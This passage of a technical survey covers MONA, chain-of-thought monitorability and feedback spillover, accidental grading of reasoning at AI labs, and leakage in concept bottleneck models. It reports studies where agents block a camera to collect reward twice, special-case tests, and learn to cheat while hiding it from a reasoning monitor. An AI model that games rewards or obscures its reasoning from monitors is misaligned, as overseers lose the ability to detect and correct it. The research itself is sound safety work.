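Optimas obtains its training comparisons in nearly the same way, by running the downstream components and scoring the result. This experiment did not test Optimas, and its learned rewards are less exact than a direct score. But the experiment suggests that a local reward derived from the final outcome would cause a leak wherever the leaked information improves the final score. Freezing the partner does not prevent this, just as freezing BiDAF did not stop the question-rewriting agent from learning odd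 queries.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to judge whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer a less restrictive version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent without watching what the agent does next. Delegating the prediction to someone more capable brings back some risk. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the leak and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the leak. Replaying the whole task and using its actual reward would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

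### What MONA costs

MONA can't teach an agent a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize that it's good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. If the overseer's approval exactly matched the future score of the best possible strategy, MONA would find that strategy. If it matched the future score of a human expert, the agent would do at least as well as the expert, but real approval is less accurate than in either case.

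The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, which becomes harder as agents become more capable. The theorem shows only that the method removes an incentive, and an agent could still stumble on a harmful strategy or have learned one elsewhere. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited and better monitoring was an easier first step.

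*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the approval problem in a third task from the original work, a small grid world. The agent should push one box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera sees this. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The released data confirm that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, while those trained with MONA and perfect approval never did.

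The follow-up then replaced perfect approval with approval from a trained model. In short pilot runs, the best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned approval is safe.

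## Keeping written reasoning apart from the pressure on the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that first writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then gives its answer. The two steps can count as modules in a pipeline, one that writes reasoning z from a prompt x and one that writes an answer y from x and z, although they normally share all their parameters. The reasoning is the interface between them, and an overseer can also read it to look for misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning still reflects how the model reaches its answer.

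Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehavior. A frontier model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, caught 95% of these cases when it was given the model's reasoning, actions and final outputs, and 60% when it was given only the actions and outputs.

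They then trained a less advanced model, lowering its reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This clearly helped early in training, when the model solved more tasks and cheated no more than before. After further training, the model still cheated, though less than it would have without the penalty, and the monitor missed almost all of the cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning. Developers have a motive to apply such pressure because any reasoning they show to users has to comply with their usage policies. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise or sanitise the reasoning for users, leaving the original unrestricted. Developers would still have other motives. For example, shorter reasoning is cheaper to run, but it gives a monitor less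 to read. Baker and colleagues expect that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models, which they call a monitorability tax.

### How a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

Even if developers follow this advice in the natural way, by scoring only the answer, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a penalty on the answer can change the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that training can put some pressure on reasoning even when developers don't compute the reward from it.

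Let T be the reward for completing the task and P a penalty, zero or negative, that depends only on y. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update to the model's parameters θ is the average of

(T + P) · (g_z + g_y), with g_z = ∇ log p(z | x) and g_y = ∇ log p(y | x, z).

Multiplied out, this is

T g_z + P g_z + T g_y + P g_y.

The penalty appears in two of these terms, and both can change the reasoning. P g_y trains the answer by changing the parameters θ, which also produce the reasoning z. A model that learns to leave something out of its answers may therefore start leaving it out of everything it writes. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover. P g_z acts on the reasoning directly, making it less likely if a penalised answer tends to follow it. They call this conditional spillover.

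Suppose every answer is correct and gets a reward of 1, minus 1 if it mentions a certain file. Answers mention the file 80% of the time after reasoning that mentions it, and 20% of the time after reasoning that doesn't. The average reward is then 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the file and 0.8 when it doesn't. If half the reasoning mentions the file, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of that mention is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15. Training therefore makes the reasoning less likely to mention the file, even though only the answer is scored.

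### Mind & Face and reward targeting

Drori and colleagues tested two remedies, each of which changes one part of the update. Mind & Face, an idea that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed earlier, uses one model (the Mind) to write the reasoning and another (the Face) to write the answer. Each has its own parameters and its own update:

Mind: (T + P) · ∇ log p_M(z | x)

Face: (T + P) · ∇ log p_F(y | x, z)

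What the Face learns about answers can no longer carry over to the Mind through shared parameters. But the Mind's update still contains P, so conditional spillover remains.

Reward targeting keeps a single model and deletes the term P g_z:

T g_z + (T + P) g_y.

In the file example, both kinds of reasoning now receive a reward of 1, and the gradient of −0.15 becomes 0. Parametric spillover remains because P g_y still changes the shared parameters. Reward targeting drops only the penalty, so the reasoning is still trained on whether the answer was right, whereas MONA drops all of the later reward from the earlier step's update.

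With both remedies in place, the updates are

Mind: T · ∇ log p_M(z | x)

Face: (T + P) · ∇ log p_F(y | x, z)

and the penalty trains only the Face. The two models still affect each other through T, since whether the task succeeds depends on what the Face writes.

Adding a second model at most doubles the computation, according to *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a July 2025 research note that was the team's first account of the problem. The computer has to hold both models in memory, and the Face has to process the whole text again before continuing it. Training runs took 30% longer, though the team had not tried to make this efficient. A smaller Face would need less computation and memory, and the Face's job is probably easier than the Mind's.

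### Results in three environments

Drori and colleagues compared five kinds of training run in each environment: no penalty, the penalty alone, the penalty with each of the two remedies, and the penalty with both. They averaged each result over ten runs. To measure spillover, they also applied the penalty's test to the reasoning, but never trained on that score.

| Environment | Model | What the penalty targets | Effect of the penalty on reasoning | With both remedies |
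|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal task | Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the checking script | Mentions become rarer | No spillover, high training reward |
| Polynomials | Qwen-14B | Writing the expanded derivative | The expansion disappears | Expansion mostly returns, same training reward |
| Questions with hints | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Mentions become much rarer | Mentions return, training reward near zero |

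In the terminal task, the model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a script that checked it. The researchers randomised the accepted answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the script. With the penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading the script. This is interface drift, because the reasoning still looked like an account of how the model had reached its answer but more often left out the decisive step.

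The penalty took two forms in this environment: a search for the word "verifier" and a language model's judgement of whether the text discussed reading the script. Both caused spillover. The spillover from the second form matters because a penalty on a single word might just make that word rarer everywhere. In the research note's earlier version of the task, with Qwen3-4B, the penalty based on a language model's judgement also lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 82.6%.

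The polynomial result is harder to interpret. The model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the prompt included examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require writing out the full expansion. If the expansion disappears from the reasoning, the model may have stopped writing down a step it still performs, or it may have switched to the product rule. The test searched for the expanded expression, which doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

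In the third environment, the correct answer was randomised and could be known only from a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint in the reasoning but lowered the training reward, and the two together brought it close to zero. The training reward is the sum T + P, so a low value can have more than one cause. If the penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, a total of zero could come from correct answers that mention the hint or from wrong answers that don't.

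One plausible explanation is that spillover had been helping the Face keep the hint out of its answers. In ordinary training, the penalty also removes the hint from the reasoning, which makes the answer less likely to mention it. The remedies prevent this, so the Face has to learn to use a hint without mentioning it, even while reading reasoning that discusses it openly. The Faces in the other two environments learned to do something similar, but they were larger models with different tasks. A larger Face or longer training might close the gap. The abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement, meaning that they improve monitoring or task performance without making the other worse. The results fit that description in the first two environments but not in the third.

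These experiments also concern reasoning that the model didn't have to write down. Drori and colleagues see no conflict between these results and earlier findings that reasoning stays readable when a model can't complete the task without it.

### Larger models

Drori and colleagues urged developers to test for spillover in frontier models. Two studies from October 2026 use models of up to 120 billion parameters. Neither tests Mind & Face or reward targeting, but both are relevant to how well the reasoning can be shielded from pressure on the answer.

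In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models, with no separate penalty, on rewards that depended only on the output but conflicted with the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. Depending on the model and task, the trained models did what the faulty reward favoured in 59–100% of outputs. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases on average. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the output was three times too long.

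Here the penalty P is zero and the fault is in the task reward T. Reward targeting would have no penalty term to delete, and Mind & Face would still train both models on T. The two methods therefore protect reasoning from a penalty that developers can separate from the task reward, but not from a mistake in the task reward.

Yan and Hewitt's own remedy is to add a description of what the reward favours to the prompt during training. A language model proposes descriptions based on sampled outputs and their rewards, and they keep the one that most raises an untrained model's reward. The model being trained then discusses the actual reward in its reasoning, and monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This doesn't stop the model from following a faulty reward, but it makes the problem easier for an overseer to notice.

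Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train the reasoning directly, but reward it for being informative about the answer instead of for looking acceptable. They sample n pairs of reasoning and answer for each prompt and give each pair the reward

(1/|y|) · [ log p(y | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σ_k p(y | x, z_k) ) ],

where |y| is the answer's length and z_k runs over all n pieces of reasoning. The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the others. A separate penalty limits changes in which answers follow a given piece of reasoning, so that the model can't easily raise the reward by giving its reasoning a private meaning. A gradient mask applies the reward only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty only to the answer tokens.

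The method was tested on GPT-OSS-120B after the model had been trained to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and readable. On a set of difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24%.

They also repaired a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing this in its reasoning. The repair raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, so the monitor still missed most of it. False alarms on honest solutions rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on the answer tokens, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions. Simply rewarding longer reasoning had little effect.

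The mask in this method separates tokens, but both gradients still update the same parameters, so the penalty on the answers could in principle change the reasoning.

### Checking the boundary in the running code

All of these designs assume that the reward doesn't depend on z. Anthropic (2025) stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, in a risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

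Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed the model's reasoning. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so its answers to those problems did not depend on information hidden in the wording. The test would not detect whether the model had stopped mentioning a topic.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. It suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. This check would miss a problem affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would catch an error as rare as the earlier one at most about 1% of the time.

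Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that can cover far more episodes. Developers replace the reasoning in a recorded episode with other text z′, leave everything else unchanged and check that

R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y).

If the reward comes from a language model whose scores vary, they compare the difference with the usual variation between repeated scores. A reward that passes the test ignores z, but it can still cause spillover because the term P g_z arises anyway.

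OpenAI found a similar error in its own training after building a system to scan past runs for it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that the error did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader, a language model that scores outputs, handled 1.5% of the episodes. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed about constant during that training. The reviewer found this reassuring but not conclusive. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one affected episode in a thousand, and lost reward only there, it could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing either average. The review adds that spillover from training on outputs may plausibly have affected monitorability more than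 this small amount of accidental grading.

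## Intermediate supervision and leakage in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, every part of the interface has a name and a correct value, so developers can train the interface directly and researchers can measure how each training method changes it. Developers cannot train a model's written reasoning this way because nobody has labels for what it should contain. They can only protect it from training pressure that would distort it.

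Such a model might identify birds from photographs. Its concept module outputs one number for each of several named attributes, called concepts, such as "has black wings" or "has a curved beak". Its label module predicts the species from these numbers alone. Training requires photographs labelled with both concepts and species, but the finished model needs only a photograph. A birdwatcher who notices that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that number and see whether the predicted species changes.

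### Three ways to train one interface

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three ways to train these models. Here, g is the concept module, f is the label module, x is the input, c is its true concepts, and y is the correct final answer. L_C is the loss on the concepts, and L_Y is the loss on the final answer.

Independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

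Sequential: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c) and is then frozen, and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

Joint: g and f together minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ].

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, although f receives g's predictions at test time. Sequential training fits f to those predictions but doesn't pass gradients from L_Y back to g. Joint training does pass them back, and weights the concept loss by λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary end-to-end training of the same network.

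Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset has 36,369 knee x-rays, which the model grades from 0 to 3 for severity of arthritis. Its ten concepts are ones radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The CUB dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no concepts. Because the labels for individual photographs were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had.

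| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The x-ray figures are root mean squared errors. The end-to-end model has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

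On x-rays, using concepts does not reduce performance, and two of the three methods beat end-to-end training. On birds, accuracy is lower than with end-to-end training by 6.5 points for independent training, 6.8 for sequential and 2.4 for joint. Joint training's average concept error is no worse than that of the other two methods, so this measure would not reveal any change that joint training makes to the concepts.

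Interventions gave a different ranking. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the grade error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had been slightly worse than the other two without corrections. A joint x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts. This test doesn't apply to the end-to-end model, because its internal values have no agreed meaning and a person wouldn't know how to correct them.

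Interventions also helped the independent model most on birds, partly because the label modules of the other two models took unbounded scores as input instead of probabilities. To correct a concept in those models, Koh and colleagues had to use an extreme score from the training data in place of the true value. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

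### How one number can carry two facts

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The true value of "has red wings" is 1 for both, so a label module that receives only this concept can be right half the time. A jointly trained concept module can instead output 0.6 for one species and 0.7 for the other. Both numbers are above 0.5, so an accuracy test counts the concept as correct on every photograph, but the label module can identify every bird by using a cutoff of 0.65.

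With cross-entropy, these outputs give an average concept loss of 0.43, whereas an output of 1 for every bird would give 0. But they reduce the species loss from 0.69 to almost 0, so they lower the joint objective whenever λ is below about 1.6. Raising λ does not remove the incentive to leak, because the concept module can output 0.98 and 0.99 instead. These values add only 0.015 to the concept loss, so they lower the joint objective until λ reaches about 46, provided the label module can respond to such a small difference.

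Now a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are red and sets the concept to 1. The label module then predicts the second species for every bird, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50% even though the correction is correct.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. Depending on the concept, the joint model's grade error was between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than its 0.42 with all ten. A predictor given the true value of the same concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint model must therefore have passed a lot of information about the grade through a number that was supposed to describe, for example, bone spurs. The sequential and independent models had errors of 0.56–0.76 and 0.58–0.79, much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

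### Leakage without a gradient

Sequential training does not reward the concept module for encoding the species, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because no gradient from the task reaches the concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues had already found a counterexample in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". With every 4 and 5 removed from the data, both concepts were always false and gave no information about the answer. The sequential model still scored 69%, when it should have scored 50%.

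This happens because a concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". If a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, it will get a slightly higher probability of being a 4. The label module can learn from such differences, just as the voice assistant's interpreter could learn from stray commas.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, reproduced the effect with four clusters of points in a plane. The clusters have heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is whether a point is above 0. The clusters at −2 and 1 belong to one class and those at −1 and 2 to the other, so knowing the true concept does not help predict the class. But if the concept module applies the usual sigmoid function to the height, the cluster centres get probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which are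 different enough to recover the class. A simple classifier was right 85.6% of the time when it received the probabilities and 49.5% when it received only the yes-or-no predictions.

### Training the label module on true concepts

Independent training prevents the label module from learning such codes, because the module receives only the true concepts during training. But this also means it never learns which of the concept module's predictions are unreliable.

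Suppose belly colour identifies one of two species perfectly, but the belly is often hidden, so the concept module gets its colour right only 60% of the time. Wing colour indicates the correct species 90% of the time, and the concept module always reads it correctly. An independently trained label module learns to rely on belly colour and correctly identifies 60% of birds when it uses the concept module's predictions. A sequentially trained label module learns to rely on wing colour and correctly identifies 90%. If a birdwatcher then supplies the true value of both concepts, the independent model's accuracy rises to 100%, while the sequential model's stays at 90%.

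This mismatch explains why Koh and colleagues' independent x-ray model was the worst of the three without corrections and the best with them. On birds, the mismatch made almost no difference to accuracy. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise reports similar accuracy for an independent model (70.4%) and a sequential one (69.9%).

### Binary concepts and missing concepts

Another remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the label module receives it, so that 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1. Researchers call rounded concepts hard and unrounded ones soft. Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one class consisted of points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty itself helped identify the class. Accuracy on that dataset was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with hard ones. Lockhart and colleagues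 brought accuracy back up to 95.2% by running the concept module many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging. This method did not bring back the leak in the four-cluster data.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, traces the lower accuracy of hard models to two causes. First, the concept set may be incomplete, leaving out information in the input that would help predict the answer. Second, most models predict each concept separately. If a blurry animal is equally likely to have fur or scales, a model that draws the two concepts separately will give it both or neither half the time.

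To fix the second problem, Havasi and colleagues use an autoregressive concept module, which predicts the concepts one after another so that each prediction takes account of the earlier ones. They tested it on CUB and counted how often a model got every concept right for a photograph.

| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
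| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified the most species in this table but almost never got all the concepts right for a photograph. Koh and colleagues used the same λ for birds and reported an average concept error of 3.1%. The two results are compatible, because 3.1% of 112 concepts is about 3.5 mistakes per photograph.

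The hard models beat the sequential model, but their label modules had an extra layer and they trained for at least twice as many passes through the data, so their lead is not good evidence that rounding helps. The intervention results are more informative. As Havasi and colleagues replaced more concepts with true values, the hard models improved, while the soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse.

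For incomplete concept sets, they add a side channel, a group of extra binary concepts that have no labels and learn from the final loss. To see how much of the relevant information the named concepts contain, they estimate a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I is mutual information. The score is 1 when the input adds nothing to what the concepts reveal about the answer. Havasi and colleagues trained models with only some of the CUB concepts and found that a hard model with a side channel matched the accuracy of a soft joint model. When they averaged out the side channel, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without one. The missing information was therefore in a known place that they could switch off, and interventions on the named concepts still worked. Nobody knows what each unlabelled concept means, however, so the side channel makes leakage easier to measure but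 not to read.

### Scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for information about the final answer and another for information about other concepts. Write ĉ_i for the predicted value of concept i, c_i for its true value and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The concepts-task leakage score is

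CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) ),

averaged over all the concepts. In the red-wing example, the true concept reveals nothing about the species and the predicted one reveals it completely, so the score is 1. The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max( 0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)) ),

averaged over pairs. It is positive when two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do.

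Parisini and colleagues compared the leakage scores with how much accuracy models lost when every predicted concept was replaced with its true value. Across six versions of three artificial datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.48 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. Ordinary accuracy is not enough to predict this loss. Two models that classified images of simple 3D objects got essentially every concept and final answer right, but when given the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 points of accuracy while the model with λ = 0.1 lost none.

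Leakage fell as λ rose but did not reach zero. Above a λ of about 10, models often failed to learn the final task. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a label module too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. Parisini and colleagues found the most serious problem in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number. These models leaked regardless of their settings, and stronger concept supervision typically made interconcept leakage worse.

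A low concepts-task leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest score, 0.002 compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The score also treats each concept separately, so if the number for "has red wings" actually records beak shape, the score may be high even though beak shape is on the list of concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose I(y; ĉ | c) instead, the information about the answer that all the predicted concepts together add once the true ones are known. This would be zero in the beak shape example. On artificial data, their estimates mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, though a few were negative, which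 is impossible for the true quantity.

Interventions are still a useful cross-check. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that revealing all the true concepts raised a hard model's accuracy but sharply lowered that of a soft model trained without human concept labels.

### What binary concepts cost in 2026

Hard concepts reduce performance much more on some datasets than on others. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft designs with an unrestricted network.

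| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models scored about 60 points higher while predicting 98–99% of the concepts correctly. That extra accuracy must therefore come from leaked information. A developer who switches from soft to hard concepts on such a dataset loses it, because the concepts that make up the interface don't contain enough information for the task.

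Missing information probably doesn't explain all of the hard models' loss on Pascal-Part, which has four times as many concepts as classes. Two versions of the same hard model design had the same concept accuracy on this dataset, but one scored 70% and the other 52%. Some of the loss probably occurs because hard models are difficult to train, and better training might recover it.

The hard models had almost no concepts-task leakage on any of the three datasets. Besides rounding, developers can penalise the extra information directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this with an information-bottleneck penalty.

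### Why birds look like a free lunch

Hard concepts do not reduce task accuracy on CUB, because of how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values, and no two species share the same set, so the values identify the species. A concept module can therefore recognise the species by any means and output that species' concept values, including the colour of legs that are not in the picture. Rounding does not prevent this, and the concepts-task leakage metric does not detect it, because the true labels contain the same information.

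Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much this happens. The species-wide labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that predicted only what each photograph showed would therefore disagree with the species-wide labels about 18% of the time, so a concept error of 3% suggests that the model is recognising the species first. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the original labels identified only 37.5% of birds. They don't treat this as a ceiling, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes.

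They also measured how accurately a linear probe could identify the species from a joint model's concepts. Rounding the concepts lowered the probe's accuracy from 69.0% to 68.5% with species-wide labels, and from 57.2% to 52.1% with labels for individual photographs. In a separate test, restricting the concept module to small patches of the photograph lowered the probe's accuracy to 43%. Joint training raised it to 55% but reduced concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

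Interventions also work less well when concepts are labeled for individual photographs. In informal experiments with such labels, joint models identified about 70% of test birds and a sequential model about 40%. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered accuracy to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential model. Independent models were the most accurate with true concepts, at 40–50%, but identified almost no test birds from their own concept predictions.

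Those experiments also suggest that freezing the label module would not keep leaked information out. A label module from sequential training did better on the training photographs when given a joint model's concepts, which it had never been trained on, than when given the concepts it had been trained on. The joint model's concept module had apparently expressed the extra information by changing which concepts it switched on, in a way that the label module could use without retraining.

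### Leakage that people can still correct

If real concept sets are usually incomplete, a model without leakage will usually be inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues for allowing leakage but keeping it separate from the values that people correct. This "benign leakage" has to supply the information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept has to stay in the part of the signal that an intervention changes.

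To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the final answer when every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f( g(x | C := c) ), y ) ].

g(x | C := c) is the concept module's output after someone sets every named concept to its correct value and leaves the rest unchanged. If the module outputs only the named concepts, training the label module f on this output uses the same loss as independent training. In a leaky model, it trains f to respond properly to corrections while still using the extra information.

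The main test used a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent model identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs and a heavily weighted L_int identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and responded better to interventions. Without L_int, a model with the same number of unlabelled outputs barely improved when it received the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that mattered most to each label module for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0. This suggests that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as a model without leakage does. But other inputs also affect the decision, and the 500 unlabelled outputs account for most of the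 26-point advantage, so someone who reads the 22 concepts sees only part of the reason for a prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, and argues that a non-leaky model would have equally incomplete concepts and make worse predictions. The argument does not cover cases where the leaked information is the problem, like the applicant's nationality in the loan experiment. A model that responds correctly when someone changes its named concepts could still base its decision on nationality through an unlabelled output.

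## When intermediate supervision helps the final task and when it costs accuracy

Training with concept labels produced lower error than end-to-end training on knee x-rays but higher error on bird images. Theory explains part of this difference, but it treats adding intermediate labels and blocking the final loss as separate choices, and a developer can do either without the other.

### Verifying a system part by part

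In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye compare a car trained end to end with one built from modules that each have a clear meaning. Their proof is about how many examples a tester needs to confirm a very low failure rate. A system that fails with probability 2ε produces on average one failure in 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples, the tester can't tell a failure rate of 2ε from one of ε.

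Suppose a car overlooks another vehicle only if its camera detector and its radar detector both miss it. Write z_1 to z_T for component failures that must all happen together. If earlier failures make each later one at most c times as likely, then

P(all fail) ≤ cᵀ · P(z_1) · P(z_2) · … · P(z_T).

With two detectors, c = 1.1 and a million examples in which neither detector fails, the method shows with 99% confidence that the chance of a joint failure is below about 5 in ten billion. A tester who recorded only the joint outcome on the same examples could show only that it is below about 2 in 100,000.

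The result depends on the detectors failing almost independently. If both miss the same unusual trailer, c is very large and the bound is useless. Measuring c is hard because it requires counting joint failures, the rare events the method was meant to avoid having to count. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely instead on prior knowledge, such as the fact that dangerous cars are close and so easier to detect.

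Their bound for the whole car also includes failures that happen even when every module works properly, such as an exploding tyre, which they assume are very rare. The same term covers accidents caused by anything the interface can't express, like an obstacle of a type nobody listed, so the guarantee depends on how complete the interface is. The abstract also refers to exponentially fewer training examples, but the proof supports that claim only for validation.

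### Tasks that gradient descent can't learn from the answer alone

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that some tasks become learnable only with intermediate labels. Its main example is parity, where the task is to decide whether an unknown half of the positions in a string of d bits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

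Suppose the task is to tell whether four of eight bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If the relevant positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and they contain 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is "odd". A learner that has found three of the four positions still does no better than chance, because the fourth bit changes the answer half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is getting closer. With 32 bits, half of them relevant, there are about 601 million possible sets of positions.

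Wies and colleagues add a label for the parity of each pair of relevant positions, then for each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. In the example, the label for positions 2 and 3 is "odd" and the label for 5 and 8 is "even". Each of these labels depends on only two bits, and 32 bits contain just 496 pairs, so the learner can find each pair separately.

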